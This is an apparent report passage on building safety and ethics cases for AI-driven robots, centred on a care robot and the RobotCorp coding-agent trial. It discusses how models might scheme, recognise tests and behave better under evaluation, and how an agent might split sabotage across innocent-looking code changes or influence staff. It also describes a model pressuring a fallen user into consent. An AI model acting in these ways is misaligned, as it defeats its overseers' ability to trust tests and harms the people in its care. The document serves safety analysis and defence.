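| Proxy metric | The share of correct video frames replaces noticing a person in time to stop | Look for cases with a good score and a bad outcome |
| Averaged results | The report gives 97% for all pedestrians | Ask for the number of cases and misses in each group |
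| Dropped condition | "By day and night" disappears from the model's requirement | Compare both versions and find a situation that satisfies only the lower one |
| Narrowed count | The test includes only people whom the labellers noticed | Check a sample of the original recordings |
| Merged groups | Wheelchair users become "other pedestrians" to reach 59 cases | Compare the groups in the report with those agreed in the consultation |
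| Missing owner | The model's developers rely on a remote operator, but nobody tests staffing | Ask who is responsible for each requirement and what result they produced |

The care robot's guardrail is an example of a dropped condition, because its one-sentence description left out whether the user was responsive. Such losses are hard to see when tracing upward from the test, because the remaining requirement is clear and the test passes. A reviewer should therefore start some traces from the ethical requirement, with a particular person in mind. The reviewer might picture a girl in a wheelchair at a crossing after dark, then ask which requirement covers her, how many people like her were in the test, and what the car does if the model fails to detect her.

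Software can confirm that every requirement is linked to a test, and statistics can show whether the test was large enough. But someone has to judge whether the lower-level requirement still means what the people consulted intended, and it helps to show those people the final wording and some of the failures. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, recommend using causal models of the system and its surroundings to check more rigorously whether a set of requirements is complete. They accept that some uncertainty will remain because the world is complex. The team should record in the safety case where it remains, including any groups they could not test adequately.

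## Building the argument when the component is a general-purpose model

An engineer who finds that a pedestrian detector misses wheelchair users can collect more pictures and retrain it, but can't do the same with a language model that a robot uses to ask a fallen user what happened. Another company trained that model, probably before anyone planned the robot, and may sell access without revealing the training data. The *integrator*, the company that builds the model into a product, can write a requirement to recognise refusals in slurred speech, but can't apply it to the two of the six AMLAS stages that cover data and learning, because the other company has already finished them. The integrator may be able to train the model a little further on its own examples, but the original training will still shape most of what the model does.

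The integrator therefore cannot flow requirements down into the model, so it has to find out how the model behaves and then place requirements on the parts of the system it can still change.

### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two ways of assessing AI. *Upstream safety* concerns what a model can do wherever anyone uses it, such as evading human control or helping someone make a bioweapon. *Downstream safety* concerns harm in a particular setting. A humanoid robot in a care home, for example, needs limits on its force because frail people may move unpredictably. The same robot in a factory mainly endangers maintenance staff, so the most important control may be a way to disable its autonomy before they start work.

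The table adapts their comparison and adds a question about the care robot.

| | Upstream | Downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A capability, such as automating cyberattacks | A hazard in a known setting, such as a wrong dose from a syringe pump |
| Reasoning | Test what the model can do, then refine it | Trace how faults or intended behaviour could cause harm |
| Main controls | Further training, filters, monitoring | Backups, diverse components, rigorous development of critical parts |
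| Question about the care robot's language model | Would it help someone to make a poison? | Would it mistake the user's silence for consent? |

A model could do well on the upstream question and badly on the downstream one, or the reverse. McDermid and colleagues note that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, have succeeded in tens of per cent of attempts in some evaluations, while a safety-critical system might be allowed one dangerous failure in a million hours. Whether the jailbreaks matter depends on the product. Someone lying on her kitchen floor has little reason to trick her robot, but a customer might well try to trick an online pharmacy's assistant. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues more generally that concrete harms come from the combination of a model and its use, so even good tests of the model alone can't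 adequately reveal them.

Integrators can still use upstream research to identify possible failures. This research has identified general causes, such as *distributional shift*, which occurs when a model meets conditions unlike those in its training data. McDermid and colleagues suggest interpreting each cause in context. For a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany, engineers would ask whether the road signs differ, and whether signs that look the same have the same meaning and size. For the care robot, they would ask how the speech of a frightened person on the floor, perhaps with the television on, differs from the speech in the model's training data.

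### The general-purpose module

The top claim in the BIG argument's general-purpose module is that the model's capabilities "do not cause unacceptable outcomes". The team supports it one capability at a time, by arguing either that the model is unable to cause such an outcome or that controls reduce the risk. Habli and colleagues adapted this structure from a 2024 proposal by Clymer and colleagues, which contains four kinds of argument:

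- *Inability*: the model could not cause the outcome in any realistic setting.
- *Control*: existing measures would prevent the outcome.
- *Trustworthiness*: the model could cause the outcome but reliably behaves as intended.
- *Deference*: a credible AI adviser judges that the model is safe.

McDermid and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a strong inability argument without understanding the model's internal workings. They are more sceptical of deference, because an adviser trained on similar data may have the same blind spots as the model it is judging.

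Habli and colleagues require the team to define "unacceptable outcomes", which could apparently include ethical harms. A model developer could include deceiving or manipulating users, but not "overrides this user's refusal of an ambulance", because the developer doesn't know about the robot, the user or the refusal. The integrator has to make the claim about that outcome in the system module, and can cite the general-purpose module only for broader claims on which it depends.

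Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, extend the BIG argument for integrators who use closed models in safety-critical products. Such models already appear in clinical assistants and in software that explains a driverless car's decisions as it drives. Feakins et al. warn that developing these models can be too complex for assurance methods designed for one context, so the integrator has to consider both upstream and downstream questions.

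### The dispute over capability-based safety cases

Developers of frontier models have good reasons to base safety cases on capabilities. They can't list every product that will contain a model, and some capabilities are worrying in any product. Habli and colleagues accept that this is true when models hide their behaviour during tests or undermine human oversight. Early testing can also give researchers time to develop safeguards before a capability causes harm. Clymer and colleagues cite the use of safety cases in six British industries as a reason to adopt them for AI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on them in 2024.

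*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by the same three researchers as *What's Your Context*, criticises typical safety cases for frontier models for relying on tests that found no dangerous behaviour to show that a finished model is safe to release. Aircraft engineers test their engines, but they consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not because it has flown a few times without crashing. A safety case for a frontier model should likewise cover what the developer removed from the training data, how the model was trained and what the developer will do after release.

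Clymer and colleagues could reply that they deliberately limited their framework to deployment decisions and that others could adapt it to decisions about training. Their critics accept that capability tests could be an important part of a fuller case. The two sides disagree more about how much the tests prove than about their value. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) endorses research on frontier safety cases but also calls technical solutions for general-purpose AI necessary but not sufficient.

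The larger problem for ethical requirements is the threshold for harm. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that such a definition leaves out sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Care robots in every home in the country could flatter lonely users into agreeing with them without the harm reaching the threshold.

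The critics also disagree among themselves about one proposal. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a red team write a *risk case*, arguing that the system is dangerous, for regulators to read alongside the developer's safety case. McDermid and colleagues think this might have considerable merit when so much is uncertain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which Habli co-wrote, as he did the McDermid paper, objects that Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. For ethics, one clear attraction of a risk case is that it would give someone the job of presenting users' objections at full strength.

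### Narrowing the task and designing around it

The integrator's most effective step is usually to give the model less to do. In the care robot, the model could simply label the user's response after a fall, rather than manage the whole conversation and decide whether to call for help. It would have four labels: agrees, refuses, no response or unclear. Ordinary software would then apply R3′, which requires the robot to call for help if the user is unresponsive but to respect a refusal temporarily.

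The narrower task is much easier to assure because the team can measure how often the model labels a refusal as agreement, and can compare the results for users with different accents. But a freer model might comfort the user or detect that she sounds confused. The team should record the loss of these possible benefits, since they have to weigh it in the ethics argument.

In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, Alexander (2026) recommends building a wider system around a generative AI tool to compensate for its mistakes. The effort may be closer to developing custom software than to using a purchased program, and the team may find that a promising prototype isn't viable. He is especially cautious about letting such models directly control safety-critical actions, which he thinks should happen only after extensive research and work on standards.

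To derive requirements on the surrounding system, the team can apply the prompts of a hazard and operability study to the model's output:

- *Omission*: the model returns nothing because the internet connection has failed. The robot must treat this as a fault in the robot and ask again with a recorded question, since it is not evidence that the user is unconscious.
- *Commission*: the model reports agreement when nobody spoke. The robot must check for speech before it accepts an answer.
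- *Other than*: the model labels a voice on the television. The robot must mute the television or confirm who is speaking.

These prompts would miss a privacy requirement. If the supplier runs the model on its own computers, the robot could send the supplier a recording of the user and her visitors after a fall. The team could have the robot convert speech to text in the home and send only the words, but the model would then not receive the user's tone of voice, which might reveal distress.

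### What the supplier can provide

The integrator also needs evidence about the model itself. Other industries have long bought components with safety documents, but McDermid and colleagues warn that it is difficult to assure a part without knowing its use. One of them advised on an electric motor that carmakers might fit to every wheel, to the rear wheels only, or to the rear axle and each front wheel. Analysing every arrangement was harder than analysing one actual car, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

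*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) reports a trial that shows how this problem looks to a customer. The customer is RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work beside people in factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The researchers chose this older model because Google DeepMind had published a safety case for it, which concerned *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues a goal that its operators don't share.

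The published case was of little use to RobotCorp. It covered use inside Google and relied on Google's oversight, which customers don't receive with the model. It also concerned severe harm, which the researchers took to mean losses of more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. Nobody had resolved the defeaters identified in the case and by its reviewers. Barrett and colleagues add that although the case was presented as an inability argument, its dependence on oversight arguably made it a control argument.

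They want suppliers to provide three things that are normal for components in other safety-critical markets:

- *Conditions of use*: the assumptions behind each safety claim and what the integrator must do to make them true.
- *Failure information*: known ways in which the model fails or could be attacked, with some indication of how often.
- *Capability results tied to a version*: test results detailed enough for the integrator to decide how capable an adversary its own controls must withstand.

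For the care robot, a useful condition of use might be "tested on adult speech in quiet rooms". This would show the team which tests to run, though it would not prove that the model understands a user on the floor. Integrators have limited power to demand such information. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems, concludes that integrators lack good ways to examine the problems they inherit without rules on how information should be shared along the supply chain. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the European Union's code commit to keeping documentation current and sharing information with those who build on their models. If a supplier won't answer a question that the safety case depends on, the integrator has to choose another model, narrow the task further or treat the unknown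 as a defeater.

### Ethical requirements set by the developer

Some suppliers publish a description of how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) reorganises the Spec around underlying values because more capable models need judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists these values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI sets the boundaries, product developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within the limits set by both OpenAI and the developers.

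Such a specification is in effect a set of ethical requirements that the supplier wrote before the integrator consulted anyone. This often helps, because a team that wants its robot to be honest about uncertainty can choose a model whose developer wants the same. But the supplier's values are general, and a local requirement may resolve a conflict between them differently than the supplier would.

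Suppose the user has told the care robot's team that she hates being pressed. The local requirement is that the robot asks once about calling for help and then accepts her answer for at least a minute. She falls and says no. Because head injuries can go unnoticed, a language model that runs the whole conversation and is trying to minimise harm might ask again, mention bleeding in the brain and continue until she gives in. The model has to balance the Model Spec's commitment to human agency, which would favour stopping sooner, against its commitment to minimising harm, which could favour another warning. Once she gives in, the software that applies R3′ receives "agrees" and places the call, and every log would show that she consented, although the robot had worn her down.

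The team could instruct the model to ask only once, since the Model Spec gives product developers authority within OpenAI's boundaries. It would be safer to have the robot ask the question in fixed words and use the model only to label the answer, so that the model cannot try to persuade her. If a local requirement conflicted with one of OpenAI's firm boundaries, instructions should not override the boundary, and the team would need a different model or design. The safety case should record the conflict, the decision and who made it.

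A specification is also evidence only of what the developer intends, and the model may behave differently. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, notes that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version of its specification. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in philosophy to the previous one, but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the reader or the model what to do in difficult cases. The fallen user is a difficult case, so the team has to test the model's behaviour rather than infer it from the document.

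### Tests that a model may recognise

The team should test the complete robot in conditions like a real home's. It can repeat the staged falls that test R3′, adding mumbled answers and varying the accent, background noise and distance from the microphone. The team also has to test the exact instructions it gives the model, since a small change in wording can alter the model's answers.

A sufficiently capable model may also infer that it is being tested from clues such as an artificial scenario or a name that often appears in benchmarks, and behave better than it would in use. This can happen without a hidden plan, because training may have taught the model to be careful in situations that look like an assessment.

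Tests understate how often a model misbehaves if it recognises some of them and always behaves well in those cases. If it misbehaves at rate r when it doesn't suspect a test, and recognises a share s of the test cases, the tests will show a rate of r × (1 − s). A model that pressures one user in ten but recognises 90% of tests would appear to pressure only one in 100. Normally, 299 clean results would support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. If the model recognised 90% of those tests, only about 30 results would be informative, and they would support a claim of no better than about 10%. The team usually doesn't know s, because a model can suspect a test without revealing it.

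Barrett and colleagues list this problem as a defeater and rate its severity as high for inability arguments, which depend on the model showing its full capabilities. They cite a 2026 incident involving an OpenAI agent and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an example of an AI system showing stealth and awareness of its situation. They expect inability arguments will probably no longer be viable for the most capable systems.

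The same defeater does not apply to their control arguments, because a check on the model's output can work whether or not the model was honest in its evaluation. The care robot's team can therefore test its safeguards with deliberately wrong labels. An engineer makes the system report "agrees" after an actor has clearly refused, and the team sees whether anything stops the call. The language model's behaviour does not affect the result. If users consent to monitoring, the team can also compare test results with the first months of real use, and investigate if the model behaves worse in homes.

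### Layers of protection

Developers often call their safeguards guardrails. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which introduces a study by McDermid and three colleagues, asks whether the idea of guardrails is too simple and looks to safety engineering for more specific controls. One principle from that field is to arrange controls in a hierarchy and never rely on just one. Engineers try to remove a hazard before they try to make it less likely, and they also limit the damage in case prevention fails. The following table applies this order to the risk that the care robot calls for help against the user's wishes.

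| Layer | In the care robot | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | The language model has no direct means of placing a call | A later software update adds one |
| Restrict the output | The robot accepts only the four labels | The model returns the wrong label in the right format |
| Check independently | A simple detector listens for "no" and "stop" | Neither component recognises the user's accent |
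| Involve a person | A support worker listens before sending an ambulance | The worker has too many calls |
| Limit the consequences | The user can cancel by voice or with a wristband | She is too dazed to use either |

The layers add less protection if they fail together. Suppose the language model mislabels one refusal in 100 and the detector misses one in 100. If these errors are independent, both will fail in one refusal out of 10,000. But if the detector misses half the refusals that the model mislabels, both will fail in one out of 200. McDermid and colleagues warn that this can happen when the model and its checker share training data, or when a developer adapts one underlying model to do both jobs. Buying the checker from another supplier may not help if both suppliers trained on the same recordings.

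They also suggest a useful way to count incidents. An early version of Google DeepMind's framework proposed keeping incidents below a set number, which seems unacceptable if each incident could be a catastrophe. The target makes more sense if an "incident" is any occasion when one layer has to stop something, because several layers would have to fail before anyone was harmed. For the care robot, the team would count every time the detector overruled the language model. If the count rose, the team would know that the first line of protection was weakening while users were still safe.

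Models that act as agents, using tools over many steps, need controls that work during the task. In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) observes that important risks in such systems emerge during execution and that governance standards do not by themselves provide controls that engineers can implement. For example, a standard might require human oversight, but someone still has to decide which of the agent's actions need a person's approval first.

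### When the model changes

A safety claim about a general-purpose model can become outdated even if the integrator changes nothing. The supplier may replace the model, or revise its behaviour specification and train later versions to match. For instance, OpenAI's October revision adjusted some default behaviours that an integrator might have been relying on.

RobotCorp's case deals with this by limiting its claims to a particular configuration of model version, surrounding software and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may still propose code, but it must pass the evaluations again before it can add code to the product. The care robot's team could adopt a similar rule. A new model would label users' answers in the background while the old one remained in control, and the team would compare the two models' results for each group of users before switching.

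This works only if the old version remains available. The integrator should therefore ask for a fixed version and a notice period in its contract. It also needs a fallback in case the supplier withdraws the model before testing is complete. For example, a robot could understand only a few set phrases and connect the user to a person for anything else.

### The RobotCorp trial

Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy worked on the RobotCorp case for 12 weeks, with help from a team leader and the method's developer. Their top claim was that the coding agent had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm meant any death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million, over the lifetime of products containing the agent's code.

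They allocated half of this risk to human malice, a quarter to mistakes by the agent and a quarter, or 1 in 40,000, to scheming. They developed only the scheming part, which the table summarises, and left the others to separate cases, so the trial shows little about ordinary coding errors.

| Part of the argument | Claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The agent lacks the stealth and awareness of its situation needed for sabotage | It may recognise tests, or cause harm too quickly to need stealth |
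| Physical protection | Hardware limits on the robot prevent harm even if the code is bad | No evidence or specific defeaters listed yet |
| Code oversight | Checks catch enough harmful changes before they enter the product | The checking tools may share blind spots, and the required detection rate has no value yet |
| Protection of the evidence | The agent can't corrupt the case for its own safety | A ban on safety staff using the agent is only a policy, so someone could break it unnoticed |

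The team claimed a probability below 1 in 40,000 for harm through the robots' code alone, which uses the entire allowance for scheming and leaves none for harm through RobotCorp's other systems. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they have not divided this allowance, and they list the lack of a derivation for the 1 in 10,000 figure as a defeater.

They recorded 18 defeaters, 11 of them against the inability argument, which they expect to remove from the next version. They recorded none against the physical protections, probably because they had done little to develop that part. The lack of defeaters is not evidence that the protections are strong, and much of the remaining argument depends on them.

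The section on code oversight shows more clearly how a team can respond to a defeater. Google DeepMind's case had assumed that oversight designed for human employees would work equally well on an AI agent. The RobotCorp team dropped this assumption because nobody had measured whether it holds. They assume instead that the agent writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer and can spread a harmful function across several innocent-looking changes. The checks therefore have to examine the agent's whole history of contributions, on computers that the agent can't alter. Testers would plant harmful changes and count how many the checks catch, but they have not yet gathered any of this evidence.

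The team found further gaps by comparing its case with British government guidance on malicious employees. The team had not considered that the agent might influence staff or help an outsider get into the company's systems. An analysis limited to the agent's own actions would have missed both.

The trial team concluded that it could not justify deploying the agent as first proposed. It revised the proposal to limit the agent to product development and add controls, and changed the question to whether RobotCorp should pay for more safety work. The case supports continuing only in that a deployment argument might succeed if the company builds the controls and the evidence is favorable. Nobody estimated whether the productivity gain would justify the cost.

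The case is still incomplete as an ethical argument. Its definition of unacceptable harm would allow one worker to be injured, and it has no claim about whether the robots record the people beside them. RobotCorp gets cheaper software, while its customers' employees bear much of the physical risk. The justice module would require the company to state what those employees gain and whether anyone has consulted them.

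## Applying the method to robots

A robot that misunderstands an instruction may pull on a stiff arm or carry a hot pan past a child, whereas a chatbot that does so produces wrong words, which its user can often ignore. A robot strong enough to lift a saucepan or support a leg can also hurt someone. It works within reach of people, and sometimes brings a camera into bedrooms and bathrooms where nobody would otherwise put one.

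People have little time to correct the robot. A robot hand moving at half a metre per second travels 50 centimetres in the second it might take someone to notice a mistake and say "stop". A support worker who takes ten seconds to open a video link can't prevent the contact. The team therefore has to make most of the ethical decisions in advance and rely on software to apply them.

### What the robot safety standards cover

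The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has separate standards for industrial robots and service robots. The first part of the industrial standard, ISO 10218, is ISO's *Robotics* (2025), which does not apply to a care robot because it excludes healthcare robots, service robots and consumer products. The second part still contains useful limits on contact. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, the second part distinguishes between clamping a body part, which the person can't escape, and pushing one that can move away. Pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, and force limits for broad surfaces such as the robot's arm. But a robot could stay within all these limits and still hold a woman's wrist after she has asked it to let go.

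ISO 13482 is more relevant to homes. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, and a revision extends it to service robots in personal and professional use, though not to medical devices. A final draft of the revision was awaiting formal approval in mid-2026, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), describes its scope as "limited primarily to human safety". It has clauses on mental stress, autonomous decisions and people's awareness of nearby robots, and adds one on cybersecurity and data privacy. The material on mental stress takes up about a page, compared with 17 pages for an annex on the performance of safety functions. No clause heading mentions dignity, consent or fair treatment, so a team needs other guidance for these, such as BS 8611.

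IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports another objection, from the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee. The update covers hazard identification and risk assessment, but Lee argues that it has no limits, test methods or enforcement suited to the complexities of people and robots working together. The 2024 draft does have verification sections for many hazards, including collisions and autonomous decisions. Lee's objection is more persuasive for harms that depend on a relationship, such as a user gradually letting the robot make decisions for them.

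Humanoids add further problems because, according to Prather in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, existing standards overlook dynamic stability, emotional influence and untrained users. Stability matters because a robot that balances on two legs may fall on its user if someone cuts the power. ISO is drafting a standard for self-balancing robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, but it covers only industrial settings. A team building a home robot can therefore use the standards to support claims about injury, but has to develop its own requirements and tests for most ethical harms.

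### Enforcing ethical rules on a working robot

SLEEC@run.time is a method for making a robot follow SLEEC rules while it is working. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, April 2026) presents the method, using a firefighting drone as the example. After eliciting and checking the rules, the team builds software that enforces them during operation.

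*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, by the same researchers, applies the method to a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre. Nine rules govern the robot's behaviour as it helps patients with diabetes to exercise and keep to a diet. It counts their repetitions with a camera and receives heart rate, activity and glucose trends from a smartwatch.

| Rule | When | Usual response | Exceptions, in order |
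|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Patient is ready to train | Greet her in her language and start | She cares about privacy: close the door first. Room is too warm: ask to keep the door open. Permission was not asked: do nothing |
| S1a | Patient agrees to an open door | Greet her and start | None |
| S1b | Room is too warm and she refuses an open door | Close the door and alert a nurse | None |
| S2 | Patient is not exercising | Show the next exercise after one minute | Too few repetitions: encourage her. Already encouraged: ask what she wants. Physical problem: suspend the session and alert a nurse |
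| S2a | Patient complains of tiredness while exercising | Encourage her | She prefers silence: do nothing |
| S3 | Someone asks for her data | Share it | No consent or no authority: refuse and explain |
| S4 | Patient asks for food between meals | Explain why she can't eat yet | Low glucose: give an approved snack and inform a nurse |
| S5 | Patient isn't ready at mealtime | Remind her | Asleep: wake her gently within five minutes, or else alert a nurse. In REM sleep: let her sleep and inform a nurse. At risk of low blood sugar: alert a nurse |
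| S6 | Patient is ready to eat | Deliver the meal | She wants something outside the diet: explain the diet and deliver the meal. Exercise results allow a change, or she is very distressed: deliver an approved alternative |

The enforcement software works in a loop called monitor-analyse-plan-execute. The monitor translates sensor readings into the conditions used in the rules, so a room at 26°C or above becomes "too warm". The enforcer analyses these conditions and plans a response by running the rules. The executor turns that response into tasks, such as displaying an exercise. Once the robot's ordinary software can safely switch, it carries out these tasks instead of what it had planned. Because the rules are separate from that software, the team can change a rule without reprogramming the robot.

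The researchers call a situation "ethics-respectful" if it triggers no rule, provided that the rules are complete. It is "ethics-critical" if a rule applies and the robot can still put things right, and "ethics-disregarding" if the robot can't return to acceptable behaviour, for instance because a rule is missing. But the software can't detect a missing rule. If no rule covers undressing, the enforcer won't intervene when a robot undresses a patient in a corridor.

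### The tests of SLEEC@run.time

Four researchers reviewed the rules in individual interviews. All worked in areas related to computer science and had published on SLEEC methods. They found the rules generally clear and correct, and improved them with their suggestions. One proposed S2a, which covers a patient who complains of tiredness. They disagreed about S3. Two thought withholding data without consent protects autonomy, while another saw it as a legal duty. The rule's designers adopted the legal view. The interviews did not include patients or nurses, who could better judge whether encouraging a tired patient feels supportive or bullying.

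In the main experiment, the researchers generated 750 test cases with random conditions. The software chose the expected response every time, taking 76 milliseconds on average and no more than 93 milliseconds in 99% of cases. That is fast enough to decide about a snack, but a hand moving at half a metre per second would travel about four centimetres in 76 milliseconds, so faster controls inside the robot still have to limit force and prevent collisions.

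In a further 5,500 tests on artificial rule sets, the time to run the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. But running a set about the size of the largest published one considered, which had 39 rules, took only 15 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

The expected answers came from the formal meaning of the rules, so the perfect score shows that the software follows the rules, not that the rules are right. In this version of the language, an exception counts only if every exception before it also applies. Suppose a patient completes all her repetitions and hurts her knee on the last one. The first exception to S2, too few repetitions, does not apply, so the software never reaches the exception for physical problems. It waits a minute and shows her the next exercise. The researchers chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and say that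 the robot's ordinary software should handle severe physical problems. A safety case would therefore need separate evidence that it does.

S1 also appears to contain a mistake as printed. If a patient wants privacy and the room is too warm, the robot should ask whether it may keep the door open. But the last exception tells it to do nothing if permission "was not asked", so it would never ask. The intended wording is probably "was already asked", and the program may be correct. A test that compares the software with the formal rule could pass whether or not the program has the same mistake, but a nurse who saw the robot do nothing would notice the problem.

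The experiment also did not test perception. The researchers supplied conditions such as "the user is sleeping" directly and used a small wheeled robot instead of the humanoid, so that sensor errors would not affect the results. They then demonstrated S2 on ARI, a real humanoid, which displayed an exercise and asked the user how to proceed. This prototype did not include time limits such as the one-minute rest. The researchers acknowledge that their rules may be incomplete, that the experts' opinions are subjective and that results from one controlled set-up may not generalise.

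They also suggest that teams could adapt the rules to individual users, although De Sanctis and colleagues describe SLEEC rules as expressing socially recognised values and not personal preferences. Some adaptation seems necessary to protect dignity. One patient may be grateful to be woken for lunch while another finds it humiliating, so a single rule for the whole centre would be wrong for one of them.

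### Robots that take open-ended instructions

The rehabilitation team could write nine rules because it knew what the robot would do. A general-purpose model can turn a request such as "get the house ready for my sister" into a sequence of tasks that nobody listed beforehand. For example, it might move a walking frame out of the hall to tidy up.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes three jobs that foundation models now do in robots. The models recognise objects the robot has not encountered before, plan tasks from instructions in ordinary language and, in some robots, turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. High average success would not be enough in a home. A robot that dressed someone every morning and succeeded 95% of the time would still fail about 18 times a year.

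A robot may also succeed at something it should have refused to do. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of this problem. In 2022, Hundt and colleagues found that a robot using CLIP, a model that matches images to words, acted on toxic stereotypes. In 2024, Azeem and colleagues found that robots controlled by language models routinely failed to reject dangerous or unlawful instructions, including instructions to take away people's mobility aids. Limits on force would not prevent this, because a robot can take someone's walking stick without using much force. Both studies tested older models, so their failure rates don't describe current robots, but a safety case should include the same kinds of test.

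Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, released in 2025, tests whether models recognise undesirable robot behaviour. Its designers based some of the situations on hospital injury reports. The best result in the original study agreed with human judgements 84.3% of the time, using written principles that a model had generated. The score measures judgement about situations described in text or shown in images, so a robot that gives the right answer may still fail to detect a child behind a door.

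### SafeGate: checking each command

Obi and colleagues propose SafeGate, a system that examines each command before the robot plans how to carry it out. A language model looks for four kinds of hazard at each of three levels (the task, the surroundings and the user), which makes 12 checks. The categories draw on ISO 13482 and a general standard for machinery. This table applies the categories to the command "help me into my nightdress".

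| | Task | Surroundings | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Sleeve pulls on a joint | Robot trips on a rug | Her shoulder is stiff |
| Psychological | Undressing exposes her | Her grandson is in the room | She may not want the camera on |
| Operational | Thin fabric is hard to grip | Lamp is too dim for the camera | Robot can't hear her soft voice |
| Consequential | She is left half-dressed if the task fails | Clothes on the floor trip someone later | She can't undo the buttons at night |

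The psychological row explicitly covers privacy and dignity, and the consequential row covers harm that occurs after the robot has finished. The model also has to list what is unknown about the user instead of assuming that all is well.

SafeGate next matches each hazard to a template that people have written, containing conditions that would prevent it. A fixed set of rules then decides what to do. The gate rejects the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented. It asks the user if critical information is missing. If a hazard has no template, it asks the user to create one, which is a lot to expect of someone with dementia. Otherwise it authorises the task and writes a *task safety contract* with three kinds of condition. For the nightdress, these might be:

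- an *invariant*, which must always hold: the curtains stay closed while she is undressed;
- a *guard*, which must hold before a particular action: she has agreed before the robot removes anything;
- an *abort condition*, which stops the robot: somebody else enters the room.

Software checks the plan against the contract and monitors it during the task. When an abort condition halts the task, the monitor rejects every further action so that the planner can't override the halt. If a visitor walked in, the robot would stop and leave the woman undressed in front of the visitor. For ethical hazards, the contract therefore needs a safe way to finish, such as covering her before stopping.

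Obi and colleagues tested the gate on a benchmark of 230 commands. The results cover 83 safe commands, 100 unsafe ones and, judging by the percentages, 46 ambiguous ones.

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
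| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot ask |

SafeGate best balances accepting safe commands with blocking unsafe ones. Its main advantage seems to come from the structured analysis, since it also used GPT-4o. Because it accepted none of the 100 unsafe commands, a team could claim with 95% confidence that it would accept fewer than about 3% of similar commands.

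The results for ambiguous commands, in the last column, are more worrying. Obi and colleagues describe these as commands where the right response is to ask for more information, such as "bring the bottle from the fridge" when nobody knows what is in the fridge. SafeGate asked for more information on only 13 of the 46. They say it could resolve some of the others by reasoning, but they don't report how many it authorised or whether those decisions were right. Consent often depends on asking, so a robot may treat its user badly even when it guesses correctly.

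In a simulator, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks, while RoboGuard authorised 28 of them. The scenarios included no safe tasks, so a system that refused everything would also have scored perfectly. The results from a real robot are only qualitative, and none of the results show separately how well SafeGate detects psychological hazards. The fixed rules also depend on the language model's analysis, so if that analysis doesn't identify undressing with the grandson present as a problem, the gate won't reject the task for that reason.

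### ARGOS: finding hazards during design

*ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to find unusual combinations of hazards earlier. It begins with an instruction such as "deliver hot soup while a child is playing". Software picks out the important elements and looks up their attributes in a collection that experts prepared. For instance, a child moves unpredictably, and soup has to stay level. A language model then combines up to three risk factors. In this example, it predicts that if the robot stops suddenly to avoid the child, which is the usual safety measure, the soup may spill and scald her.

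In a second stage, the model uses the robot's capabilities and relevant passages from ISO 13482 to write a requirement. In the soup example, the requirement limits how hard the robot may brake, which a general instruction to stop for children would not do.

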